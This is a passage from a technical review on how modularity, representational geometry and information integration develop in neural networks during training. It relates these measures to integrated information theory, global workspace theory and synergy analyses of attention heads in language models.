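The same study shows that comparing only the first and last checkpoints can mislead. The researchers plotted each document by this number of dimensions and by how easily the model's activity distinguished it from other documents. The deep layers of eight trained models all ended up in one small region of the plot, while most of the 156 untrained networks drifted away from it. Pythia-1.4B's deep layers were in the region at step 0, before any training, and jumped back into it between steps 256 and 512. Song and colleagues could tell that step 0 was different only by examining how activity changed from one layer to the next. Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 256 and 512, so it is unclear how sudden the jump was.

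Leaving out early checkpoints can change what an analysis finds later in training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) looked for features in the output weights of Pythia-1B by fitting one set of features to many checkpoints. With the early checkpoints included, 24.1 per cent of the features peaked early and then faded. When the fit started at step 256, only 0.02 per cent did. Ignoring the early part of the original curves without refitting gave 25.4 per cent, so the difference came from which checkpoints went into the fit. This result concerns features of weights, not effective rank, but the same thing could happen to modules of units if researchers identify them by pooling checkpoints.

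Studies of unit modules cover different parts of training, and *Pre-carved Niches* covers only the very start, when the learning rate was still rising. Li and colleagues saw representations collapse during the same stage. A collapse leaves fewer independent patterns of activity, which could make unrelated tasks depend on the same neurons. This may partly explain why overlap between syntax and physics rose in *Pre-carved Niches*, but that study did not measure effective rank.

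### Measuring geometry and modules together

To find out whether geometry and unit modules change together, researchers would need to measure both in the same layers, on the same inputs and at the same checkpoints. The Pythia models would be practical for this because they have checkpoints at step 0, at every power of two up to step 512, and at wider intervals after that. The inputs could be the problems that Han and colleagues wrote for language, formal, physical and social reasoning.

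At each checkpoint, the researchers would calculate effective rank and build a graph of the problems, grouped by the four domains, for every layer, since an average can hide layers that change in opposite directions. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) describes a similar procedure, which calculates effective rank in all layers at chosen epochs and tracks both the lowest value and the value near the output. The researchers would then cluster each layer's units by how they respond and how they affect the output, and ablate each cluster to test whether it matters for only some domains.

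The four-unit example suggests comparing a layer with randomly rotated copies of itself as a baseline. Applying the same random rotation to all of a layer's activity patterns leaves effective rank and the graph of problems exactly the same but scrambles any grouping of the units. For measures of how units affect the output, the researchers would rotate the gradients in the same way. If the real layer scored higher than its rotated copies, its units would have structure that the layer's geometry cannot explain. For the ablations, the equivalent baseline is to remove the same number of random directions.

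A shared trend over time could produce a correlation by itself, so the researchers would train several copies of the network from different random weights and check whether, at the same step, the copies with more separate domains or a lower effective rank also have more distinct unit modules. They would also check whether unit modularity, measured against the rotated copies, changes direction when effective rank does. If this happens in every trained copy, the two are probably linked. If unit modularity keeps rising through both expansion and compression, the geometry and the modules are developing separately. If the domains separate but the units never score above the rotated copies, training has organised the network's activity without dividing its units into modules.

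## What theories of consciousness mean by integration

Modularity and geometry describe how a network's wiring or activity is arranged. Theories of consciousness are more about integration, meaning what the parts do together.

Network neuroscience measures integration and modularity separately. In *From EEG Source Localization to Brain Network Analysis*, modularity is a measure of segregation, the tendency to form specialised clusters. Measures of integration include the average number of steps between two points. A few long-range links can shorten the paths across a network without breaking up its clusters, so a network can be both highly modular and highly integrated by these measures, although theories of consciousness require more than short paths.

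### Integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi introduced integrated information theory (IIT) in 2004. Its supporters start from properties they believe every experience has, then work out what a physical system would need to support them. One of these properties is unity. Someone looking at a bedroom has a single experience of the whole room, not separate experiences of its left and right halves. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) infer that the system behind an experience must be irreducible, meaning that it affects itself as a whole in a way that separate parts could not.

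To test for this, one calculates how much cutting the system into parts would change its effects on itself. The calculation covers every possible cut, and the cut that makes the least difference sets the score. If the system could be cut in two without changing those effects, it counts as two systems, however integrated each half is.

Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, compared many ways of measuring the damage. One of the simplest is

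$$\varphi = I(X_0;X_1) - I(A_0;A_1) - I(B_0;B_1)$$

where $X$ is the whole system, $A$ and $B$ are its two parts, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark one moment and the next. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. So $\varphi$ is the information that the whole's past carries about its present, minus the information that each part's past carries about its own present. The system's integrated information, $\Phi$, is the $\varphi$ of the least damaging cut.

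Two systems each have two bits, which start as 0 or 1 independently and with equal probability. In the first system, each bit copies its own value at every step. In the second, the bits swap values.

| System | Whole (bits) | Parts (bits) | $\varphi$ (bits) | Best $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each bit copies itself | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The bits swap | 2 | 0 + 0 | 2 | 0 |

In both systems, the past state completely determines the present state, so it carries 2 bits of information about it. When the bits copy themselves, each one predicts its own next value, so the whole adds nothing. When they swap, neither bit carries any information about its own next value, so all the information belongs to the whole. To calculate $Q$, we can treat a bit that copies itself as a unit connected to itself. Two such units form two separate groups. The swapping bits connect only to each other, so no division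 scores better than leaving them in one group.

$Q$ and $\varphi$ are not opposites, although they look that way in these two systems. Suppose 100 bits form a ring and each copies the bit before it. The least damaging cut divides the ring into two arcs. This breaks two links, so each arc fails to predict one of its bits, and $\varphi$ is 2 bits. The result is the same for a ring of any length, including the two swapping bits, which are a ring of two. Yet the ring of 100 has a $Q$ of at least 0.8, as calculated earlier for ten arcs of ten units. $Q$ depends on the share of connections between groups, while $\varphi$ in these rings depends on the number that cross the least damaging cut.

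The simple formula has a serious flaw: it can be negative. Suppose the two bits that copy themselves always start with the same value. The whole then carries only 1 bit of information, but each part still carries 1 bit about itself, so $\varphi$ is 1 − 2 = −1. The wiring is the same as in the first row of the table, and the bits still have no effect on each other. Networks with many near-copies of units, such as those trained with dropout, could get misleading scores for the same reason.

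#### From cuts to conscious systems

IIT avoids this problem by treating all the system's possible states as equally likely at the start, whatever states it usually visits. Its current version also scores one state at a time. For a system in state $s$ and a possible next state $\bar s$, the intrinsic effect information is

$$ii_e(s,\bar s) = p(\bar s \mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p(\bar s \mid s)}{p(\bar s)}$$

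where $p(\bar s)$ is the average probability of $\bar s$ over all current states. For the swapping bits, the next state is certain and its average probability is 1/4, so the result is 2 bits. If noise lowered the probability of the correct next state to 1/2 without changing the average, the result would be only 0.5 bits. A similar formula measures how specifically the current state points to a past cause. The system's integrated information, $\varphi_s$, is how much the least damaging cut takes away, on the cause side or the effect side, whichever is smaller.

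The next step is to compare overlapping sets of units and keep the set with the highest $\varphi_s$, which is called a complex. In a three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, one pair of units scores 0.17 and all three together score 0.13, so the pair is the complex. The third unit is outside it even though it interacts with the other two. According to IIT, only a complex is conscious. The capital $\Phi$ has a narrower meaning in this version. It is the sum of the integrated information of all the causes and effects that the complex's subsets specify, and of the relations between them, and it stands for the quantity of consciousness.

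In IIT, a network made of two unconnected groups has no integrated information as a whole, but each group may be a complex by itself. If the groups are weakly connected, the whole may have some integrated information, but if one group has more, that group is conscious instead of the whole. IIT could therefore predict that a network suddenly divides into several small conscious systems as it becomes more modular, rather than gradually losing consciousness.

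Finding modules with $Q$ or the n-cut does not show that this has happened. Searching for the lowest n-cut resembles searching for the least damaging partition, but the n-cut adds up connection weights, and a heavy connection may carry little information. The n-cut also leaves out the direction of the connections, which matters a great deal in IIT.

No one can check these implications directly in a large network. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, point out that $\Phi$ is not well defined for real physical systems and that no one has computed it for one. Its value depends on what counts as a unit, how long a time step lasts and which differences in a unit's activity count as different states. IIT uses the choices that give the highest integrated information, which means searching through them all. Researchers have so far computed only proxies, which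 Barrett and colleagues distinguish from approximations. Tegmark's classification of proxies allows 420 combinations of options, although only a handful meet his minimum requirements.

### Networks that run in one direction

In IIT, a set of units has integrated information only if it has both causes and effects within itself, and every possible cut disrupts them. A feedforward network, in which signals only move from earlier layers to later ones, fails this test. Shardlow and Przybyła (2022) explain why in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, following an argument by Tononi and Koch. The first layer takes its values from outside, so nothing else in the network affects it, and it can't be part of an integrated set. With the first layer excluded, the second layer also takes its values from outside the remaining set, and the same reasoning rules out every layer in turn.

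The simple formula can give a positive value for a one-way system. Suppose bit A receives a new random value from outside at every step and bit B copies A. The past state of the whole system gives 1 bit of information about B's next value, but neither bit's own past helps predict its next value. So $\varphi$ is 1 bit, although IIT assigns the system zero. Tegmark's comparison confirms that an earlier official measure, from IIT 3.0, is zero for one-way systems and that the simple formula need not be.

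The image classifiers that Filan and colleagues studied are all feedforward, so their $\Phi$ is zero before training, after training and after pruning. Their n-cuts changed a good deal, but these changes cannot have reflected changes in integration as IIT defines it. In recurrent networks, $\Phi$ and modularity could change together.

#### Which system is the language model?

A transformer is also feedforward while it produces one word. Attention lets later positions in the text draw on earlier ones, but within a single pass no layer sends anything back to the layers before it. But to produce the next word, the model adds the word it has just chosen to its input and runs again. The relevant system could be a single pass, the whole loop or the computer that runs it, and Shardlow and Przybyła argue that none of these is conscious according to IIT. Their example is Google's conversational model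 LaMDA, but the argument covers any transformer.

They reject the loop because each pass is tightly connected internally but sends only one word to the next pass. They compare this to two people talking, who exchange words without forming a single consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) similarly describes the loop as "a very shallow form of iteration", with no lasting state except the text.

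The link is narrow, because one choice from a vocabulary of 50,000 words carries at most about 16 bits, while a layer's activity consists of thousands of numbers. But once the loop is closed, the last layer affects the first, so the argument that eliminates the layers one by one no longer works. The comparison with two people is also weaker than it looks. IIT excludes the pair because each person's brain has far more integrated information than the two brains have together. If a single pass of a transformer has no integrated information, it cannot exclude the loop in the same way.

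The case against the loop is stronger if IIT applies only to physical hardware. The theory is about units that someone could observe and manipulate, and a transformer's neurons are usually numbers that a general-purpose chip calculates in turn. Shardlow and Przybyła conclude that simulating a system does not reproduce its consciousness, even if the simulation does everything the original does. They add that computer hardware is unlikely to be conscious, because it consists of tightly integrated modules with limited connections between them. Under IIT, though, this counts mainly against the computer as a whole and leaves open whether some of the modules are small complexes.

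If the hardware is the relevant system, the modularity of a trained network's weights is very weak evidence about the hardware's integrated information. Training changes the numbers in memory, but the same chips with the same wiring can run the network before and after.

Researchers could test the part of this dispute about the loop by calculating $\varphi_s$ for a toy language generator with a few binary units, once with the output feeding back into the input and once with that connection cut. The toy would have to be very small, because the processing time of the software that Shardlow and Przybyła considered grows as $n \times 53^n$ for $n$ units, so each extra unit makes the calculation more than 50 times longer. A positive result for the closed loop would show that the loop's narrowness is not enough to rule out integration. The question about hardware instead requires an agreed way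 of dividing a chip into units and time steps.

### Segregation and integration together

Before IIT, Tononi worked with Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman on a measure that treats segregation and integration as equally necessary. The idea behind it is that every experience is unified but is also one of a vast number of possible experiences. The brain activity behind it should therefore combine parts that work together with parts that do different things. Their measure, neural complexity, starts from the total dependence among $n$ units:

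$$I(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(X_i) - H(X)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a unit or about the whole system, in bits. The formula gives zero when the units are independent and grows as they come to depend on each other. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman call this quantity integration, although by itself it is highest when all the units do the same thing. Neural complexity compares the whole with its subsets of every size $k$:

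$$C_N(X) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\frac{k}{n}\,I(X) - \left\langle I(X_k)\right\rangle\right]$$

where $\langle I(X_k)\rangle$ is the average dependence within subsets of $k$ units. As *Using Pareto optimality to explore the topology and dynamics* explains, the measure is high when small subsets are nearly independent and larger ones are increasingly dependent.

$C_N$ is 0 for four independent random bits. It is about 1.67 if the bits form two pairs of identical copies, and 1.5 if all four are identical. The difference grows with more units, so eight bits score 6.0 as four pairs of copies and 3.5 when all eight are identical. Activity that forms groups therefore scores higher than activity that is all independent or all the same.

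In this example, however, the pairs are independent of one another. IIT's test would find a cut that makes no difference to the system, while $C_N$ averages over all the subsets and gives the divided system the highest score. Neural complexity therefore cannot show that a network is a single integrated system in IIT's sense.

Tononi and Sporns also searched for networks with high neural complexity. They began with random networks, made small changes to the wiring and kept the networks that scored highest. This produced modular networks, which suggests that modules help a network combine segregation with integration, at least by this measure.

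#### How many links between clusters?

Shanahan (2008), in *On the Dynamical Complexity of Small-World Networks of Spiking Neurons*, studied how strongly the modules should be connected. He simulated networks of 1,000 neurons, of which 800 were excitatory and divided into eight clusters of 100. Each excitatory neuron started with 16 connections to others in its cluster. Shanahan then moved each of these connections to a different cluster with probability $p$, and ran 500 networks with values of $p$ between 0 and 0.15.

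He measured complexity by causal density, the proportion of ordered pairs of clusters in which the first cluster's past activity helps predict the second's activity, beyond what can be predicted from the second's own past and the remaining clusters. Causal density is low when the clusters are independent. It is also low when they all do the same thing, because then no cluster adds anything to the prediction.

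Causal density peaked at about 0.38 when $p$ was around 0.05, meaning that one connection in 20 ran between clusters. When fewer than one in 100 did, activity almost always died out. When Shanahan restarted these networks to keep them active, their causal density rose sharply as soon as there were a few links between clusters. With more links than at the peak, the clusters synchronized with each other and causal density declined.

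We can work out $Q$ for these networks from the way Shanahan built them. Counting only the connections among excitatory neurons, a share $1-p$ stays within the eight clusters and the expected share is 1/8, so $Q$ is $0.875 - p$. As $p$ increased, $Q$ fell steadily from 0.875 to 0.725, so all the networks were highly modular. Complexity rose to a peak at a $Q$ of about 0.825 and then fell. A rise in $Q$ could therefore mean more complexity or less, depending on where the network started.

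The peak may fall elsewhere in other networks. Shanahan notes that a single spike usually set off a whole cluster, so the clusters needed very few links to interact. The result also depended on the measure. When he estimated neural complexity from the same activity, it was low where causal density was high and rose only as the clusters began to synchronise. His estimate compared activity at single moments, but the sparsely linked clusters influenced each other after a delay.

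Zamora-López, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain*, tested real wiring diagrams from a worm, cats, macaques and humans. They used a simple model to estimate how strongly each pair of regions or neurons would be correlated, then measured how widely the correlations varied. This measure of complexity is zero both when all the units are independent and when they are all synchronised.

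The real networks had higher complexity than two kinds of rewired copies. The first kind kept each region's number of connections but destroyed the modules. The second kept the number of connections within and between modules but removed the hubs, the regions with unusually many connections. Because $Q$ depends only on the numbers kept in the second kind, those copies had the same $Q$ as the real network for the same division into modules, yet their complexity was lower. Removing the links between hubs also lowered complexity, by 1.5 to 4.8 per cent, but the effect was unclear in the human network, where 22 per cent of random removals lowered it more. Zamora-López and colleagues caution that high complexity on such a measure does not necessarily mean that a network integrates information well.

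### The global workspace

Bernard Baars's global workspace theory assumes that there are modules. *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* describes it as a theory in which specialised systems process information in parallel and a shared workspace then integrates their results. The workspace has a limited capacity and makes its contents available to all the specialised systems. If you notice a car coming towards you, for example, the systems for speech, memory and movement can all use that information. In this theory, integration means gathering information into the workspace and broadcasting it back to the specialised systems.

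A global workspace needs specialised modules to gather information from and a way to broadcast that information among them. Unlike in IIT, strong modularity therefore does not count against consciousness as long as information can pass between the modules. A high $Q$ is compatible with a workspace but is not evidence of one.

A better place to look is in the connections between modules. Researchers use the participation coefficient to measure how widely unit $i$'s connections spread:

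$$P_i = 1 - \sum_c \left(\frac{k_{ic}}{k_i}\right)^2$$

where $k_{ic}$ is the unit's connection weight to module $c$ and $k_i$ is its total. A unit with all its connections in one module scores 0, and one that connects equally to five modules scores 0.8. Two networks can have the same $Q$ even if the links between modules are scattered over many units in one and pass through a few well-connected units in the other. Only the second has an obvious candidate for a workspace.

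Bertolero, Yeo and D'Esposito (2015), in *The modular and integrative functional architecture of the human brain*, looked for this arrangement in people. They identified the brain's modules from scans of 24 people at rest, then examined activity in a database of 9,208 experiments covering 77 kinds of task. Connector regions, which have connections to many modules, were more active in tasks that involved more cognitive functions than in simpler tasks, but regions that connect mainly within their own module were not. This suggests that the modules work fairly independently while connector regions handle the extra communication, as one would expect if a workspace exists. The finding is weaker evidence for the theory itself, because the study did not compare conscious with unconscious processing, and connector regions could pass information between particular modules without broadcasting it to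 all of them.

The theory also implies that modularity should depend on whether one measures wiring or activity. A broadcast briefly makes activity in different modules more alike without changing the wiring, so the $Q$ of the activity would fall while the $Q$ of the wiring stayed the same.

### Evidence from brains

*Breakdown of the brain's functional network modularity with awareness* (2015) describes an experiment in which people tried to detect a visual target that a second image made hard to see, while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Modularity was lower when they were aware of the target, because activity in different modules was more strongly correlated.

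This is the most direct evidence that conscious perception can accompany a loss of modularity. The evidence concerns brief changes in activity within highly modular brains, so it does not imply that a brain with fewer anatomical modules would be more conscious. A person who sees the target may also pay more attention to it or prepare a different response, and either could increase communication between modules.

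Other experiments compare conscious and unconscious states by stimulating the brain with a magnetic pulse and recording how the electrical response spreads. Barrett and colleagues report that in conscious people the response reaches a wide area and differs from place to place. Under anaesthesia, in deep sleep and in some patients with brain injuries, it stays near the site of the pulse and looks much the same at every electrode. The perturbational complexity index, which measures the diversity of the response, is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakeful rest.

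These results fit IIT's claim that consciousness requires both integration and information, and the index is useful for assessing brain-injured patients. But Barrett and colleagues point out that the results fit global workspace theory and weaker versions of IIT about equally well. These weaker versions treat integrated information as a correlate of consciousness in particular experiments, without claiming that the two are identical.

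In brain scans taken at rest, integrated information fell between certain pairs of brain regions in 15 volunteers under the anaesthetic propofol and 22 patients with chronic disorders of consciousness. It returned to normal in the volunteers when they woke up. The affected regions are mainly in the default mode network, a group of regions that combines information from many specialised modules, so the loss may occur where information enters a workspace. Integrated information rose between some other regions during unconsciousness, but these increases were less consistent across analyses.

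The two groups shared losses only under a corrected measure that cannot be negative. Under the original formula, which subtracts the parts from the whole as in the two-bit example, they shared only increases. Both measures were calculated for pairs of regions, so they could not show how irreducible the whole brain was.

### Three meanings of coherence

Discussions of integration often use the word "coherence", which has at least three meanings here. In studies of brain rhythms, it usually means synchrony. Shanahan measured this as

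$$\Gamma = \langle\cos\Psi(t)\rangle^2 + \langle\sin\Psi(t)\rangle^2$$

where $\Psi(t)$ is how far one cluster is ahead of another in its cycle at time $t$, and the angle brackets mean an average over time. $\Gamma$ is 1 if the gap stays constant and close to 0 if it drifts through all values equally. In his networks, average synchrony rose steadily with the number of links between clusters, and above about 0.4, more synchrony meant less complexity. A very synchronised network would be coherent in this sense but poorly differentiated, which counts against it in both IIT and the work on neural complexity.

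Hod and colleagues called a cluster coherent if its units respond to related things. Such a cluster can be completely cut off from the rest of the network, so its coherence has no bearing on whether the network is integrated. Coherence in this sense is closer to what global workspace theory requires of a specialised module.

Coherence can also mean the unity of experience, such as seeing the two sides of a room as one scene. IIT takes this unity as a starting point, but none of these network measures detects it directly. Synchrony would be a poor substitute even by IIT's standards, because two identical bits that each copy themselves are perfectly synchronised but have no effect on each other. The two bits that swap values are uncorrelated at every moment, yet neither bit's behaviour can be explained by looking at that bit alone.

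## Whether integration rises with modularity during training

Two studies come closest to tracking integration while an artificial network learns. One sends noise through tiny classifiers, and the other records attention heads while language models generate text. Neither study followed modularity through training or calculated $\Phi$ as integrated information theory (IIT) defines it. Their measures also differ so much that a rise in one would not imply a rise in the other.

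### Sending noise through a layer

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, start from a quantity called effective information (EI). They give every unit in a layer a random activation, independently of the others, and measure how much the next layer's activity reveals about those random values:

$$\text{EI} = I(L_1;L_2)\quad\text{with random, independent activations in } L_1$$

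When a network processes real images, two units may be correlated only because of the images. Here only the noise varies, so any information in the second layer must have come through the weights.

A connection with a larger weight doesn't always transmit more information. For a single connection into a sigmoid unit, whose output lies between 0 and 1, EI peaks at a weight of about 2.72. At much larger weights, most inputs push the unit close to its limit, so its output varies little with the input. Weight-clustering methods treat connections with larger weights as stronger, so they could group units around connections that transmit very little information.

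To isolate joint effects, Marrow and colleagues subtract the information that each unit in the first layer shares with each unit in the second:

$$\varphi_{\text{feedforward}} = \text{EI} - \sum_{i \in L_1,\; j \in L_2} I(i;j)$$

They call this difference feedforward integrated information. It departs from IIT, in which a one-way network has no integrated information at all.

Three layers with two input bits and two output bits show how it behaves.

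| What the outputs do | EI (bits) | Sum over pairs (bits) | $\varphi_{\text{feedforward}}$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies a different input | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One copies the first input, the other reports whether the inputs differ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both copy the first input | 1 | 2 | −1 |

An output that depends only on whether the inputs differ carries no information about either input alone, so the sum over pairs misses its contribution. When both outputs copy the same input, the sum counts one bit twice, which makes the difference negative. If the inputs are independent, only this kind of overlap between outputs can make it negative. Two exact copies make the difference negative without any noise, although Marrow and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that a layer's joint effects are mostly noisy. Near-copies of units can therefore distort this measure too.

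The measure also does not test whether a layer is a single system. If we put two unconnected copies of the layer in the middle row side by side, $\varphi_{\text{feedforward}}$ doubles to 2 bits. Since $\varphi_{\text{feedforward}}$ adds up joint effects wherever they occur, it can be high in a layer that divides perfectly into modules.

#### What happened during training

Marrow and colleagues trained networks on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and on handwritten digits. The flower network had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 units. They shrank the digit pictures to 5 by 5 pixels and kept only the digits 0 to 4, and the digit network had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 units. They trained three copies of each network, each starting from different random weights.

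EI changed most when the networks were learning fastest and was roughly flat once they began to overfit, improving on the training examples but not on new ones. In many hidden and output layers, connections first became individually better at transmitting noise, which raised EI, and later overlapped more, which lowered it. $\varphi_{\text{feedforward}}$ grew more in the digit networks than in the flower networks, which the researchers attribute to the digits being harder to classify.

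The digit networks were also larger, with 216 connections compared with 60, so they had more opportunities for joint effects regardless of what they learned. Training networks of the same size on both tasks, and on random labels, would separate the effect of the task from the effect of size. For now, the result is modest evidence that learning can increase joint effects between layers. *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (2011) reports a comparable rise in small artificial networks, although those networks improved through evolution rather than training.

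#### Why the networks were so small

Calculating EI requires the joint state of a whole layer. If we sort each unit's activation into eight levels, six units have 262,144 joint states and 30 units have more than $10^{27}$. The sum over pairs is much easier to estimate because any two units have only 64 joint states. An earlier version of the paper estimates this sum for two connected layers of 30 units, but its estimates of the full EI converge within ten million noise samples only for layers of up to six units.

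Extrapolating from fewer samples works for the sum over pairs, because its estimate falls steadily as samples are added. The estimate of the full EI first rises and then falls, so extrapolating from a short run could go in the wrong direction. Even the digit network's first layer has 25 inputs, which makes its values less certain than the others. The digit classifiers that Filan and colleagues clustered have hidden layers of 256 units, which is far too large for this method.

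### Synergy between attention heads

Researchers can study larger networks by measuring units two at a time. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) does this with attention heads, using a method that separates synergy from redundancy.

Depth perception is an example of synergy, because the brain gets information about depth by comparing the two eyes' images that neither image provides alone. Redundancy is the information that each eye provides by itself, such as the colour of an object that both can see. For two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a target $Y$,

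$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Unique}_1 + \text{Unique}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

and each source's own information about the target is its unique part plus the redundant part. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so researchers must define one of the four before they can calculate the rest. A common choice is to set redundancy equal to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$. Two identical copies of the target bit then have 1 bit of redundancy and no synergy. Two independent bits have no redundancy and 1 bit of synergy about whether they differ.

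Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave each model 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories ranging from grammar correction to imaginative writing. The model wrote 100 tokens (words or word pieces) in response to each prompt. At every token, the researchers recorded the size of each head's output as a single number, producing 100 numbers per head and prompt.

For every pair of heads, the researchers treated the activity at one token as the sources and the activity at the next token as the target. An extended version of the decomposition divides the information passing between the two tokens into 16 parts. They kept only the synergy that remains synergy at the next token and the redundancy that remains redundancy.

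They then averaged each head's synergy and redundancy over all its pairings, ranked the heads from lowest to highest on each, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. In a model with 100 heads, a head that ranks 90th for synergy and 20th for redundancy scores 70.

The middle layers of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models scored highest, and the early and late layers lowest. The researchers call the high-scoring part the synergistic core. They also found it in DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, when they measured experts instead of heads. They compare it to a similar arrangement in the human brain, where synergy is highest in regions far from the senses and muscles.

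The same analysis, repeated on checkpoints of Pythia-1B, tested whether training produces the core. At the earliest steps, the scores had no clear pattern across layers. A peak in the middle layers appeared gradually and then stabilised. This is good evidence that the pattern comes from learning and not from the architecture alone.

### Disabling and training the core

When the researchers disabled heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, the model's predictions changed more than when they disabled heads in random order. They also found that adding noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, much more than adding noise to random heads. Noise in the most redundant heads reduced accuracy the least. They show the size of these effects only in graphs.

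They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half, or a random half. They ran each version five times. The table gives the difference in MATH accuracy as Hedges' $g$, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group, corrected for small samples.

| Training method | Synergistic against random half | Synergistic against redundant half |
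|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | $g \approx 1.4$ | $g \approx 5.0$ |
| Learning from worked examples | No significant difference | No significant difference |

A $g$ of 5.0 means the gap was large compared with the variation between runs, but that variation may have been small. If accuracy typically varied by 0.3 percentage points between runs, the gap would be only 1.5 points.

A more serious problem with both experiments is that the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random heads come from all layers and the redundant ones from the two ends. The middle layers could matter more for mathematics for reasons unrelated to synergy. Comparing the most synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would show whether synergy predicts a head's importance beyond what its layer predicts. Without that comparison, the results show that the score picks out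 important heads, but not that they are important because they integrate information.

### Two graphs of the same heads

The finding most directly relevant to modularity comes from two graphs whose nodes are the model's heads, or its experts in DeepSeek. One graph weights the connection between each pair by their synergy, and the other by their redundancy. In every model examined, the synergy graph had higher global efficiency and the redundancy graph had higher modularity.

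Global efficiency measures how easily one can get from any point to any other:

$$E = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\frac{1}{d_{ij}}$$

where $N$ is the number of points and $d_{ij}$ is the length of the shortest path between $i$ and $j$. The two triangles used earlier to explain $Q$ have an efficiency of 0.69, and connecting every point to every other would raise it to 1. Many researchers treat global efficiency as a network's capacity to integrate information, but it measures only path lengths. *Information Integration In Large Brain Networks* (2017) therefore treats the relationship between efficiency, modularity and integrated information as something to test.

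Both graphs describe the same heads in the same trained model. One set of relationships among the heads forms clusters, and another spreads widely. If anything, this suggests that modularity and integration can coexist rather than oppose each other. It does not show how either changes when the other rises, which would require comparing different models or different checkpoints. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues followed the synergy scores through training, but they report the graph measures only for finished models.

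Part of the contrast may also come from the definition of redundancy. If one head closely copies a second and the second closely copies a third, the first and third must also be similar, so redundant heads tend to form groups. Synergy does not have to carry over from pair to pair in this way. The redundancy graph therefore resembles the tables that Lange and colleagues built from units that respond alike, and its modularity need not match the modularity of the weights.

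The synergy graph's higher efficiency, too, could simply result from synergy values being larger than redundancy values. In weighted graphs, researchers usually treat a strong connection as a short distance. If distance is one divided by weight, doubling every weight doubles the efficiency and leaves $Q$ unchanged. The published methods don't mention rescaling the two graphs or comparing them with shuffled copies. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) handles this better for its own graphs of language models, comparing each graph's clustering and efficiency with those of rewired copies in which every point keeps its number of connections.

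There is more direct evidence that groups with different jobs can cooperate. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) studied ten attention heads that help GPT-2 work out which of two people a sentence refers to. It measured how each of the 1,024 combinations of these heads affected the model's performance on the task. The strongest synergy, 0.383 with almost no redundancy, was between induction heads and heads that suppress competing words. But the strongest redundancy was also between heads with different roles, induction heads and heads that detect repeated words, so a difference in role does not guarantee synergy. Three heads had almost no effect by themselves but contributed in pairs, so testing one head at a time would have missed their contribution.

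### What the head measurements leave out

The size of a head's output is a crude summary of its activity because it ignores direction. Outputs of (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a size of 5, but they could have entirely different effects on later layers. Two heads could exchange a great deal of information through the direction of their outputs while the sizes stayed constant, and the method would find no connection. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also left out the feed-forward neurons, where most studies of specialisation in language models look for modules.

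Measuring synergy only in pairs can miss synergy in larger groups. Suppose a target is 1 when an odd number of three random bits are 1. Knowing any two of the bits doesn't help predict the target, so every pair has zero synergy, but all three together determine it. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) examined groups of three attention heads in the first layers of language models and found redundancy, not synergy. This is weak evidence against synergy in larger groups, because the analysis relies on an approximation and covers layers where one would expect redundancy anyway.

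#### The case for separating synergy from redundancy

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, defend this approach while accepting many of its limits. Rosas is also an author of the study of the synergistic core. They argue that simpler measures, such as mutual information, confuse two kinds of integration, one in which the parts share the same information and one in which they together provide information that none has alone. A perfectly synchronised network would be integrated only in the first sense. This is a good reason to keep synergy separate, despite the problems with estimating it.

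They also argue that synergy requires parts that differ, since identical parts can supply only redundant information. If so, specialisation and synergy might grow together early in training. But units can differ without forming groups, so synergy does not require modules.

The full decomposition is intractable for six or more sources, so studies of whole models rely on pairs. Riedl and Rosas say that such results describe the density of pairwise synergy and do not capture higher-order synergy. They recommend comparing each estimate with a shuffled baseline, trying more than one time step and more than one definition of redundancy, and using ablation before making causal claims. Small samples inflate estimates of synergy. The study of the synergistic core includes ablations and untrained networks but describes no shuffled baseline.

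It is unclear which definition of redundancy that study used. Its methods section describes taking the smaller contribution for each possible outcome and then averaging the results, but Riedl and Rosas say the study used the simpler rule of taking the smaller of the two totals.

#### Synergy without interaction

Both definitions can wrongly assign synergy to parts that have no effect on each other. Riedl and Rosas warn that the simpler rule can assign redundancy to uncorrelated sources. For example, the two independent bits from earlier each copy themselves and have no integrated information. Each predicts 1 of the 2 bits in their joint next state. Both definitions set redundancy at 1 bit, which leaves no unique information in either source and 1 bit of synergy.

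The study of the synergistic core measures only synergy that persists from one token to the next, but it builds on the same definitions of redundancy. Independent heads may therefore score as synergistic. If training makes the heads in the middle layers more independent, a synergistic core could appear without any increase in cooperation between them.

As a control, researchers could pair one head's activity on one prompt with another head's activity on a different prompt. The heads cannot have interacted across separate prompts, so any synergy between them must come from the method or from patterns common to all responses, such as activity that declines towards the end.

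### Whether training raises the total amount

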